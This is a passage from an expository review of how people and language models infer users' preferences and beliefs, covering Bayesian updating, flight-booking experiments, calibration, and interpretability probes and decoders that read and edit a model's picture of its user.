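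Conservatism may also be reasonable if people don't fully trust the evidence. Suppose someone suspects that half of the reported colours are random. A report of "red" is then only 1.22 times as likely from the mostly red bag as from the other bag, and the correct posterior after the same twelve draws is 69%. That person would look conservative to an experimenter who knows that every report is accurate.

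### Fitting the findings together

People can show both conservatism and overconfidence because a belief can move too little in response to evidence and still end up too strong. Suppose a man is 95% sure his wife would enjoy a year in Paris, because he would. She then makes a remark that is 19 times as likely from someone who wouldn't enjoy it. If his prior was reasonable, he should now be 50% sure. If he gives the remark half its proper weight, by treating it as only √19 (about 4.4) times as likely, he will be 81% sure, which is 31 percentage points too confident.

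Individual people may also have made large errors in the mazes, even though Bayesian models fit their average ratings well. The best model of the dot's current goal had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings of 16 people. Suppose each person's rating was the model's prediction plus an independent random error, and that these errors varied as much as the predictions themselves. The model's correlation with any one person would be only 0.71. Averaging 16 people would cut the variance of the errors to a sixteenth and raise the correlation to 0.97. We can't tell from the average alone whether this happened.

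People judging the mazes also had nearly all the information they needed. The three goals were labeled, the walls were visible, and anyone could see which route was shortest. Dunning and colleagues listed the possible answers too, but their students had to work out how a roommate's habits related to each one. People may combine likelihoods well when a scene makes them obvious but estimate them poorly for a real person. That would explain why people who know more irrelevant details about a partner are more confident but no more accurate.

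### Are these the errors of an approximate Bayesian?

Defenders of the Bayesian account reply that people may follow Bayes' rule as well as they can with limited time and memory. Calculating a probability for everything another person might think would take too long. A faster method is to *sample*, bringing a few possibilities to mind, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and judging by those. Using only a few samples produces predictable errors, which would nearly disappear with thousands.

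For example, suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a roommate will accept an invitation. An observer draws three samples, goes with the majority, and takes the share of samples that agree as their confidence. All three samples agree 37% of the time, which makes the observer certain, and the rest of the time the observer is 67% confident. Their average confidence is 79%, but they are right only 61% of the time.

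Sampling can also produce conservatism. An observer who knows that small samples are unreliable might add one imaginary sample for each of the two possible answers before calculating each answer's share. With five real samples and a correct posterior of 84%, the average estimate would be (5 × 0.84 + 1)/7, or 74%.

It could also explain why people stay close to their own view. If each sample is a small step from the last one, someone who starts from their own view and stops early won't have moved far enough. If the cola tasters started at 100% and each step closed a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, they would be at 66% after five steps, close to the average without the prize, and at 54% after eleven, close to the average with it.

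But it is easy to find a step size that fits two averages. The theory can produce too much or too little confidence, depending on the number of samples, the starting point and the correction for small samples, so a fair test has to fix these in advance. One result from Epley and colleagues is hard to explain with this theory. Time pressure lowered the average estimate for the sarcastic emails from 61% to 44% but left the plausible range almost unchanged. If people drew both from the same few samples, we would expect time pressure to affect both. Sampling also doesn't explain why irrelevant details would make people more confident, since such details don't change the posterior.

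### Two standards for an assistant

An assistant that judges its users "as humans do" could be meeting either of two standards. The *normative* standard is the belief you get by applying Bayes' rule to the evidence, and the *descriptive* standard is what people actually conclude.

The normative standard can show that an assistant is wrong even when most people would make the same mistake, but it requires a prior and likelihoods that we can trust. Experimenters can supply these for bags of chips or for the flight-booking task, which both people and language models have done, but nobody can supply them for everything one roommate knows about another. In such cases we can still compare people's confidence with how often they are right, as Dunning and colleagues did. We need this check because someone can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to bad likelihoods and still be badly overconfident, like the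 observer who assumed that travellers choose more reliably than they do.

The descriptive standard helps an assistant predict people, which it has to do to get its likelihoods right. The voicemail experiment suggests that users may overestimate how clear their messages are, especially when they write in a hurry. An assistant that expects them to mention everything important will read too much into what they leave out. Knowing how people go wrong can also help correct their errors. Researchers on a US military project responded to conservatism by having people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and letting a computer combine the judgements with Bayes' rule.

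Human performance can also show what is achievable. People identify the right shopping task from a vague opening more often than language models do, so we know the models are missing something. But human confidence is a poor target. An assistant that copied the couples in the last experiment by Eyal and colleagues would get about six of 20 predictions right and claim to have got 14 right. Training it on the average judgement of many people would cancel some of their individual errors, but it would still learn the errors most people share.

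## Do language models update their picture of a user as evidence arrives?

The flight-booking task lets researchers judge people and language models by the same normative standard. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave the task to eight language models. Most learned little from the traveller's choices and some learned nothing, but modest extra training changed that.

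### Five rounds of flights

The traveller in this study is a program with fixed preferences. For each of the four flight features, it strongly or weakly prefers high values, strongly or weakly prefers low values, or has no preference, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The researchers used 624 of them, presumably leaving out the one with no preference on any feature.

In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the traveller then reveals which one was right. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without feedback. The score therefore measures how well the assistant applies what it learned about the traveller to flights it hasn't seen before. Guessing would get a third of the sets right.

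For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with equal probability on all 624 combinations. After each choice, it discards every combination that would have led to a different choice and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the traveller takes a non-stop flight for $750 over a ten-hour trip with two stops for $100, for example, the program can rule out that the traveller cares only about paying little. No assistant with the same information could do better on average, but the program is still wrong 19% of the time after five rounds because several combinations usually remain possible.

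People also played the assistant, for 48 of the 624 travellers.

| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
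| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four more rounds of evidence. People gained eight, only about a third of what the Bayesian Assistant gained. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, so the plateau that Qiu and colleagues describe occurs mostly in the smaller models.

The researchers tried several remedies, but none helped much. They asked the models to reason step by step, in case they were answering too hastily, and replaced the descriptions of flights with plain numbers, in case the wording was hard to interpret. They also tried models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and extended the conversation from five rounds to 30. Someone who updates too little, like the people in Edwards's experiments with bags of chips, should still get to the right answer if the evidence keeps coming. That the longer conversations helped so little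 suggests the models hardly used the evidence at all.

Gemma 2 9B also took no account of how informative a choice was. A choice between two flights that differ only in price shows what the traveller thinks about price, but a choice between flights that differ in every respect could have many explanations. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the same work, explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption doesn't work for these simulated travellers, who are as likely to prefer high prices as low ones.

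A model that is right 37% of the time is overconfident only if it is more than 37% confident. To find out whether it is too sure of its picture of the traveller, we would have to compare its confidence with its accuracy.

### Why imperfect guesses teach better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on example conversations, ten for each traveller. In one version, the example assistant always recommended the flight the traveller went on to choose. The researchers call this *oracle teaching* because such an assistant would have to know the traveller's preferences in advance. In the other version, *Bayesian teaching*, the example assistant recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

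Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses (Bayesian teaching), including the wrong ones, improved the models more than training on the right answers (oracle teaching). After five rounds, Gemma reached 76% accuracy with Bayesian teaching and 61% with oracle teaching, Llama reached 75% and 62%, and Qwen reached 68% and 53%. All three had scored 37 or 38% before training, and after either kind of training they did better than the people in the study. Models trained with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

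This makes sense given what a model can learn from each example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the travellers who have made a certain series of choices would take flight A next, 25% would take B and 15% would take C. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A in every one of these conversations, so a model trained on them sees the same answer each time. The oracle recommends A in 60 out of 100 conversations and something else in the other 40, for reasons that nobody could work out from the conversation. A model trained on unlimited examples from the oracle would also learn that A is the best bet, but with few examples it may pick up false patterns that happen to fit the exceptions.

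Qiu and colleagues had expected the Bayesian guesses to work better because they would teach a model to stay uncertain when it has little evidence. But this training could also worsen a model's calibration while improving its recommendations. In the example, the right recommendation is always A, so a model that copied the Bayesian Assistant perfectly would give A a probability of nearly 100%, although only 60% of these travellers would take it. With enough examples, a model trained on the travellers' real choices would settle on 60%. Training on the whole posterior instead of the best guess should avoid the overconfidence, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that future work train models on explicit probability distributions.

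The researchers also had the traveller ask the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and a separate program picked flights based on the answers. Its picks were generally better than the models' own recommendations, so some of the models' errors arose when they turned their picture of the traveller into a recommendation. The models trained with Bayesian teaching described the traveller's preferences most accurately.

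### Hotels, shirts and real travellers

The trained models might have learned only facts about flights, so Qiu and colleagues tested them on other products without further training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its four features are distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. The web-shopping task uses real products with long descriptions, and each simulated shopper has goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian Assistant would be hard to write for this task because nobody can easily list everything a shopper might want. The table gives accuracy in the final round.

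| Model | Training on flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 54% |
| | Oracle | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 41% | 59% |
| | Oracle | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 36% | 43% |
| | Oracle | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 59% | 69% |

Much of the skill carried over, though models trained directly on web shopping did better. Bayesian teaching beat oracle teaching by less in web shopping, and by only three points for Qwen. The new tasks also kept the format of the old one, in which the assistant picks from a short list and then learns whether it was right. Users in ordinary conversations rarely give such clear feedback. The simulated travellers never change their minds, so the task can't show whether an assistant keeps relying on an outdated preference.

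The researchers then replaced the simulated travellers with 500 people, who first stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of three flights. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the first round, because most people have predictable tastes and prefer cheaper flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The trained models did improve, and those with Bayesian teaching consistently beat those with oracle teaching. But they outperformed the untrained originals in only some model families, which suggests that a good prior about people in general can be as useful as several rounds of learning about one person.

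Every assistant did worse with real people than with simulated travellers, because people often chose flights that contradicted the preferences they had stated. The Bayesian Assistant's performance fell more than that of the language models that had learned from it, and they overtook it.

The reason is probably the assistant's likelihood function, which rules out any set of preferences that a single choice contradicts. This amounts to assuming an infinite β. If someone who wants a cheap flight misreads a price once and picks an expensive one, the assistant gives their true preferences a probability of zero, and no later choice can raise it. The language models had learned only an approximate version of this rule, which seems to have made them more tolerant of such mistakes. An approximate update can therefore work better than an exact one that relies on a false assumption about how people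 choose.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Language models can make a milder version of the same assumption. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 and a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 problems. At least 15 people had answered each one.

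A gamble's *expected value* is the average amount it pays, and a simple theory of rational choice recommends choosing the gamble with the highest expected value. People often don't follow this rule. For example, many will gamble on a small chance of a large prize but play safe when a gain is likely. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48. Judging by the errors Liu and colleagues report, GPT-4o predicted the choice with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems, while most people preferred it in only about 74%. Among models of the time, the more capable ones generally overestimated how closely people follow the rule by more, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys'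 choices instead, its answers were closer to people's real choices.

We can express the gap in terms of β. In the earlier example with two flights, a traveller who picks the better flight 74% of the time has a β of about 1, and one who picks it 97% of the time has a β of about 3.5. A slightly wider gap made the observer in that example overconfident by 25 percentage points, so a model that overrates its users' rationality could likewise become overconfident about what they want. This is only an illustration, because people's departures from expected value follow patterns that no single β can describe.

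Reasoning step by step made the predictions more extreme. Llama 3 70B got better at predicting which gamble was more popular but worse at predicting how popular it was. The correlation with people's real choices rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but the mean squared error also rose, from 0.11 to 0.16. The error can rise this way because each prediction made with reasoning was all or nothing. The researchers asked for only one prediction per problem because repeated answers never varied in a sample of 1,000. If 65% of people choose gamble A, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.12, while a forecast of 50% has an error of only 0.02.

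Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. Someone who chooses that sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a rational model's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, which makes the reasoning harder, its correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87.

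GPT-4o therefore did very well by the descriptive standard, judging others as people do. It was much worse at predicting what people do, since people overrate each other too. But the ranking task can't show how confident GPT-4o would be about any one person. Two observers, one assuming a β of 1 and the other a β of 4, could rank the 47 choices identically and still differ greatly in how sure they were after each one. The experiment with gambles gives reason to expect overconfidence about users, but neither experiment measured it.

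### Guessing how sure somebody else is

Users may be unsure of their own views, and a good assistant should be able to tell. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025) tested whether models could do this, using three sets of conversations: negotiations over camping supplies, video chats between strangers, and written exchanges about bookings. The model had to estimate, for example, how certain one stranger was that they liked the other "more than would occur by chance". The researchers converted the stranger's own rating from a private questionnaire into a probability and compared the model's estimate with it. In one video chat, Llama 3.1 70B estimated 90% when the converted rating was 27%.

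The measure of success was *explained variance*, the percentage by which a forecaster reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average. The best result was about 7%, from GPT-4o on the booking conversations. On the video chats, the best model explained 2.3%, while the strangers' own guesses about how much their partner liked them explained only 2.7%.

The models did even this well only after Sicilia and Alikhani corrected their estimates with a straight-line formula fitted to 100 conversations. On average, the squared error of the raw estimates was nearly five times that of guessing the average, though they did contain some information, with a correlation of 0.14. Because this correlation is so weak, the correction works mainly by pulling every estimate towards the average, as one would expect for very overconfident forecasts.

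These figures may understate what the models could infer about uncertainty. The questionnaires asked how much people liked each other or how satisfied they were, so the converted ratings partly reflect how strongly people felt, and someone can be quite certain that they like a person only a little. The models did best on the booking conversations, possibly because those ratings came from outside readers rather than the users, and the readers also had only the text to go on.

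### How far can we trust results from older models?

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the newest model Qiu and colleagues tested came out in 2025. Evaluations of language models are normally published well after the models are released. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations and found that the typical model was 474 days old when the study appeared online.

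Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and estimated how much of each effect remained by the end of that period. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 still held and 3 had become stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Those that lasted mostly concerned models' preferences and judgements, including a tendency to praise whatever the user prefers.

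If we knew only that a finding was widely cited, we should therefore put the probability that it has faded at 78%. The kind of finding matters too. Failing to learn from a traveller's choices looks like a failure of ability, so newer models may well have overcome it. Overrating people's rationality is closer to a judgement and might last longer. But this is a guess by analogy, and the groups are small. For example, only nine of the 50 findings were about reasoning, and five of those had expired.

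Tests of newer models provide better evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons that light up red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. After two to 15 presses, the player must identify the unusual button. A red light on the first press raises the probability that the pressed button is the unusual one from 25% to 37.5%, and a green light lowers it to about 6%. A perfect player would succeed in 68% of games. The 50 human participants succeeded in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

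Models that had to answer immediately did only about three points better with 15 presses than with two, much like the small models in the flight task. Models that wrote out a short chain of reasoning gained about 11 points, and those that reasoned at length gained 40. This suggests that step-by-step reasoning can help, and that Qiu and colleagues saw no benefit because their models weren't good enough at it. Several of the models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing the right conclusion from what they had seen, but all of them were worse than people at choosing which button to press next. The button task is also much simpler than understanding a user, who may misread prices or have preferences they don't mention.

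Newer models may also have a more realistic idea of how people choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models made more human-like choices in tasks about preferences, while the large, advanced ones often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But these results concern the models' own answers, and a model that makes human-like choices might still expect its users to be more rational than they are.

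In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested some of the latest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model gave the probability of a statement about an everyday scene before and after learning one more fact. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, the average probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, it moved less when the new fact began with "Someone said that", which is reasonable if hearsay is less reliable.

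The models also gave answers at the ends of the scale more often when Jhang asked for a single number than when he asked for five estimates with weights. A model that has already answered 100% can't go any higher, so a single number can hide the effect of new evidence.

Jhang makes no claim about whether the models updated far enough, because his materials specify only the direction of the correct update. A model that updated too little or too much would still pass. Giving the same models the flight task would also test the size of their updates, because that task has an exact posterior from which to calculate how far each choice should move the belief.

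## Is there a graded belief about the user inside the model?

In the experiments with flights and gambles, researchers judged models by what they recommended or predicted. Researchers can also look for a representation of the user in a model's activations. Suppose a model recommends toys after a shopper mentions a toddler. Its activations may hold something like "70% likely to be a parent", which would be a graded belief, or they may hold only the label "parent". They may also hold no representation of the shopper, if the word "toddler" simply makes toys a likely topic.

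### Reading a user's age from activations

To train their probes, Chen and colleagues had language models play users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and collected 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute. They fitted linear probes to the activations from these conversations in Llama-2-Chat-13B. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, such as "male" or "female", and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the probe usually gives the highest probability to the answer that matches the assigned role.

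The probes for reading the user model used activations recorded after an extra prompt asking the model about the user, and reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The probes for changing the user model used activations from the end of the user's message and reached 0.91 to 0.96. Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard where users could see and change what the chatbot had inferred about them.

*How High Is 0.6?* matched these accuracies with a classifier that saw only the text, so the accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, though they don't rule it out. Viegas (2024), one of Chen's co-authors, had raised a similar doubt in a talk. If a user says they own a Rolls-Royce, the probe outputs "wealthy", but it may be detecting an attribute of the words rather than the person.

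### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To interpret a probe's accuracy, we need to know how well something much simpler would do. *How High Is 0.6?* calls this the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best that anyone could do with the full input, and the *headroom* is the gap between them. A probe can then be scored by how much of the headroom it recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

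Suppose a probe identifies parents among shoppers with 80% accuracy. In one set of conversations, a program that counts words reaches 60%, and the highest possible accuracy is 90% because some parents give no clue. The probe recovers two thirds of the headroom, the 30 percentage points between those two figures. In another set, parents keep writing "my son" and the word counter also reaches 80%, so the probe recovers none of the headroom even though it is still 80% accurate.

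Chen's conversations are like the second set. For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the reading probe scores 0.94. The ceiling is unknown but can't exceed 1, so the headroom is at most 0.08. The probe recovers about a quarter of that, but the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the true share could be zero. For education, the probe scores 0.96, slightly below the floor of 0.97.

Some of the clues the text-only classifier used weren't about the user. It had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays, say, a teenager. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat.

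Other probes pass the same check. One set of probes, trained on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true, got 97% right on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the text-only classifier was at chance. A comparable test of user models would need conversations with clues that take knowledge to interpret. For instance, a user who was at primary school during the first Moon landing is probably in their sixties, but a word counter could infer that only if its training data included similar remarks.

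Even a probe that passed this test might not show how sure the model is. Chen's probes were trained to predict users' assigned attributes. If a certain pattern of activations comes from women 70% of the time, a probe trained this way should output 70%, whether the model treats these users as probably or certainly female.

### Belief Self-Distillation

One way around this is to train on the model's own answers about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026). They used about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They chose 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI.

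For each conversation, the researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave to each option. For income, this might be 15% low, 60% middle and 25% high. Models can favour an option because of its position or wording, so the researchers used several versions of each question, varied the order of the options and averaged the results. The average is the elicited belief, b.

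They then ran two copies of the model. The first copy reads the conversation but not the question. Its activations at the end of the conversation, h, go through a matrix A that compresses them into a *user vector*, v, of 128 numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a thirty-second of the original size. The second copy gets the question but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, adds the user vector to its activations, h₂:

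v = A h

h₂′ = h₂ + B v

The second copy's answers form a distribution b̂. Training changes only A and B, to minimize the average KL(b ‖ b̂). The second copy receives no other information about the conversation, so anything b̂ captures about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. A vector that carried only the most likely answer would do badly, because KL divergence compares the whole distributions.

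To test *reading*, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's likeliest answer from the user vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for probes trained on the full activations and 41% for probes trained on random vectors. They didn't compare the probes with a text-only classifier, which would have been a harder test.

To test *writing*, they changed the vector and checked whether the model's answers changed. For example, they subtracted the average user vector for conversations where the model had answered "male" from the average for "female", and added the difference to the model's activations through B. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations each, and counted how often the answer flipped. They tried several edit strengths and reported the best one for each method.

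| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The raw activations contain at least as much information about the user as the vector, yet edits based on them had much less effect. A probe can therefore find information that is hard to use for changing the model's answers. The edits also changed free text, such as a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intentions it attributes to the user.

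The edits weren't very precise. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped 37% of answers about the other twelve. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since learning that a user is poor should probably change one's guess about the user's education. To tell a sensible revision from a side effect, we would need to know how strongly the model links each pair of attributes.

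The same study shows that probes trained on artificial clues can do poorly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained another set of probes on prompts that began with a statement such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial prompts.

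Part of the fall from 0.99 may come from a change in what counted as correct. For the artificial prompts it was the user's statement, and for the natural conversations it was the model's own answer. But the other probes performed much better under the same change in reverse. The cue-trained probes seem to have mostly learned to recognize when users describe themselves, which most don't do.

### Asking open questions about the activations

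A list of 13 attributes leaves out most of what a model might infer. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research organization Transluce trained a *decoder* that can answer open questions, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder is a copy of the model under study, trained further to take the original model's activations as input instead of text.

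It was trained on what Choi and colleagues call *revealed beliefs*. If someone asks where to renew their driver's license and the model gives the address of an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan without being asked where the user lives. The researchers had the model write several replies to such questions, used GPT-4.1-mini to judge what each reply assumed about the user, and averaged the judgements into a probability for each possible value.

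The decoder for Llama-3.1-8B was tested on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder's most likely answer matched the user's true gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, more than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. The decoder therefore seems to pick up what the model assumes about the user, including some of the model's mistakes.

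Revealed beliefs also depend on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Requests for a biography and an obituary worked better, and the researchers kept only the conversations where both pointed to the same gender. This made the data cleaner but removed many of the cases where the model may have been unsure. They found no suitable questions for the other attributes, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

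Direct questions worked badly for the larger model. Its answers matched users' true gender in 26% of cases when the question was open and 6% when it was multiple choice, compared with 47% for its decoder. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. This is a concern for Belief Self-Distillation, which learns from multiple-choice answers. Holmov and colleagues rarely had trouble getting an answer from their small models, but a larger model's answers may differ from the assumptions it acts on.

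Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to edit the model. They adjusted the activations until the decoder gave the answer they wanted, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. It did when the decoder had access to all of the model's layers. When the decoder used only one middle layer, it could often still read the user's attributes correctly, but an edit that switched its answer from "female" to "male" hardly changed the model's behaviour.

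Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by training decoders to predict a model's behaviour directly from its activations. These decoders can also reveal attributes the model has inferred about its user.

### Tracing an inference through the network

A decoder shows what a model has inferred, but not how. *Circuit tracing* estimates how much each part of the network contributed to an answer and follows those contributions back towards the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual neurons. Its method multiplies a neuron's activation by how much a slight change in that activation would change the answer, calculated using a simplified version of the network.

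Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires working out that the state is Texas. They picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions from 257 with high scores, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. The model had therefore used an intermediate conclusion that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

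An inference about a user could work in the same way. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, presumably because it has inferred that the user is French. Choi and colleagues also used circuit tracing to design edits to a model's picture of its user, and their decoder predicted how the edits would change behaviour, although it hadn't been trained on such edits. Because circuit tracing and the decoder work very differently, their agreement is better evidence for a user model than either would be alone. Arora and colleagues also report results on user modelling.

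Circuits could also help show whether a belief is graded. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the probability of each answer. For most of their 50 questions, scaling this one neuron changed the model's answer from the capital to the state. The same experiment on neurons that carry part of a user model could show whether behaviour changes gradually as the signal gets stronger or jumps from one assumption to another.

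Most of these results come from small models, but Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes an example from a much larger one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. A method that translates activations into written explanations suggested that the model was "fixated" on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The case looks like extreme overconfidence about a user, although a word like "fixated" in an explanation isn't a measured probability.

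### From the likeliest answer to a probability

Belief Self-Distillation comes closest to measuring a graded belief, because it learns from whole probability distributions. Holmov and colleagues report the entropy of the elicited beliefs on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). Each of the three models averaged between 0.44 and 0.76. For a question with two options, these values correspond to probabilities of 91% and 78% for the favoured answer, so the models' answers express some uncertainty.

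But some of that doubt may come from how the questions are worded. Each belief is an average over several versions of a question, and only 72 to 78% of the versions, on average, agreed with the majority answer. Suppose a model is completely certain every time, but gives a different answer to one version in four. The average would be 75% to 25%, with an entropy of 0.81, so the model would seem unsure about its user when it was only sensitive to wording. Reporting the entropy for each version separately would help to distinguish uncertainty from sensitivity to wording.

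The tests of reading also ignore most of the distribution. Both Holmov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues count a reading as correct if its most likely value is right. If a model's elicited belief is 55% female and 45% male, readings of 55% female and 99% female would both count as correct, although the second differs from the model's belief by 2 bits of KL divergence. Holmov and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.92, which shows that their probes are good at ranking users by how likely they are to have an attribute. But the ranking would stay the same if every probability were pushed towards 0 or 1.

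The decoder's probabilities can differ from the model's. When Choi and colleagues edited activations in 20 small steps, the decoder switched to the new attribute almost immediately, while the model's behaviour changed more gradually. The decoder's quick switch is unsurprising because the edits were designed to change its output. Still, a decoder reading of 95% doesn't always show that the model acts as if it were 95% sure.

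Even if a probe read the model's belief perfectly, the belief might not be calibrated. The probe could correctly measure 90% confidence in guesses about the user that are right only 60% of the time.

The results on PRISM leave this question open. If the decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of conversations and the truth in 61% of the same conversations, the revealed belief could have been right in anywhere from 34% to 88% of them. We would also need to know how confident the model was in each conversation.

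Nobody knows the true attributes of the users whose conversations Holmov and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer about education was "university" in 94% of the conversations, which may be a good guess about people who use chatbots or a large error. The three models were given the same conversations but had the same most common answer for only eight of the 13 attributes, so some of their answers must be wrong.

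The attributes in these studies are also mostly different from what an assistant needs to know. Age and income can help a shopping assistant guess what someone wants, but they don't show whether that person wants a toy excavator or a puzzle. Goals are harder to study this way because all the possible answers are difficult to list in advance. In the flight-booking task, the list is short enough for probes to read a full distribution over the traveller's preferences, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution the model should have.

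## Does a model act on the belief it holds about the user?

A probe can find an accurate belief about a traveller in a model's activations even if the model picks flights on some other basis. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether this happens in three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight-booking study by Qiu and colleagues. The *Bayes-trained* model was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, and the *answer-trained* model on the travellers' true choices. The *untrained* model had no training on flights.

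A model counted as a Bayesian decision maker only if it chose the flights that Bayes' rule favours, represented the right beliefs about the traveller, used those beliefs when choosing, and turned them into a choice by comparing each flight's expected utility. Good choices alone weren't enough, because many different beliefs can lead to the same choice.

### Choosing the right flights

In the fifth round, the Bayes-trained model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of the test conversations. The answer-trained model did so in 69% and the untrained model in about a third, which is the rate expected by chance. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as it should, since Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order.

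The two trained models also made different mistakes. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. For the answer-trained model, the figures were 48% and 26%. A model with nearly correct beliefs about the traveller should mistake the second-best flight for the best more often than it does the worst one.

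If two flights suit the traveller almost equally well, a model should be less certain about which to recommend. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured this uncertainty as the entropy of each model's choice probabilities. This entropy correlated with the Assistant's at 0.61 for the Bayes-trained model, but only 0.30 for the answer-trained one.

### Decisive or overconfident?

The Bayes-trained and answer-trained models were both much more confident than the Assistant. They gave their favoured flights average probabilities of 74% and 72% respectively, compared with 46% for the Assistant.

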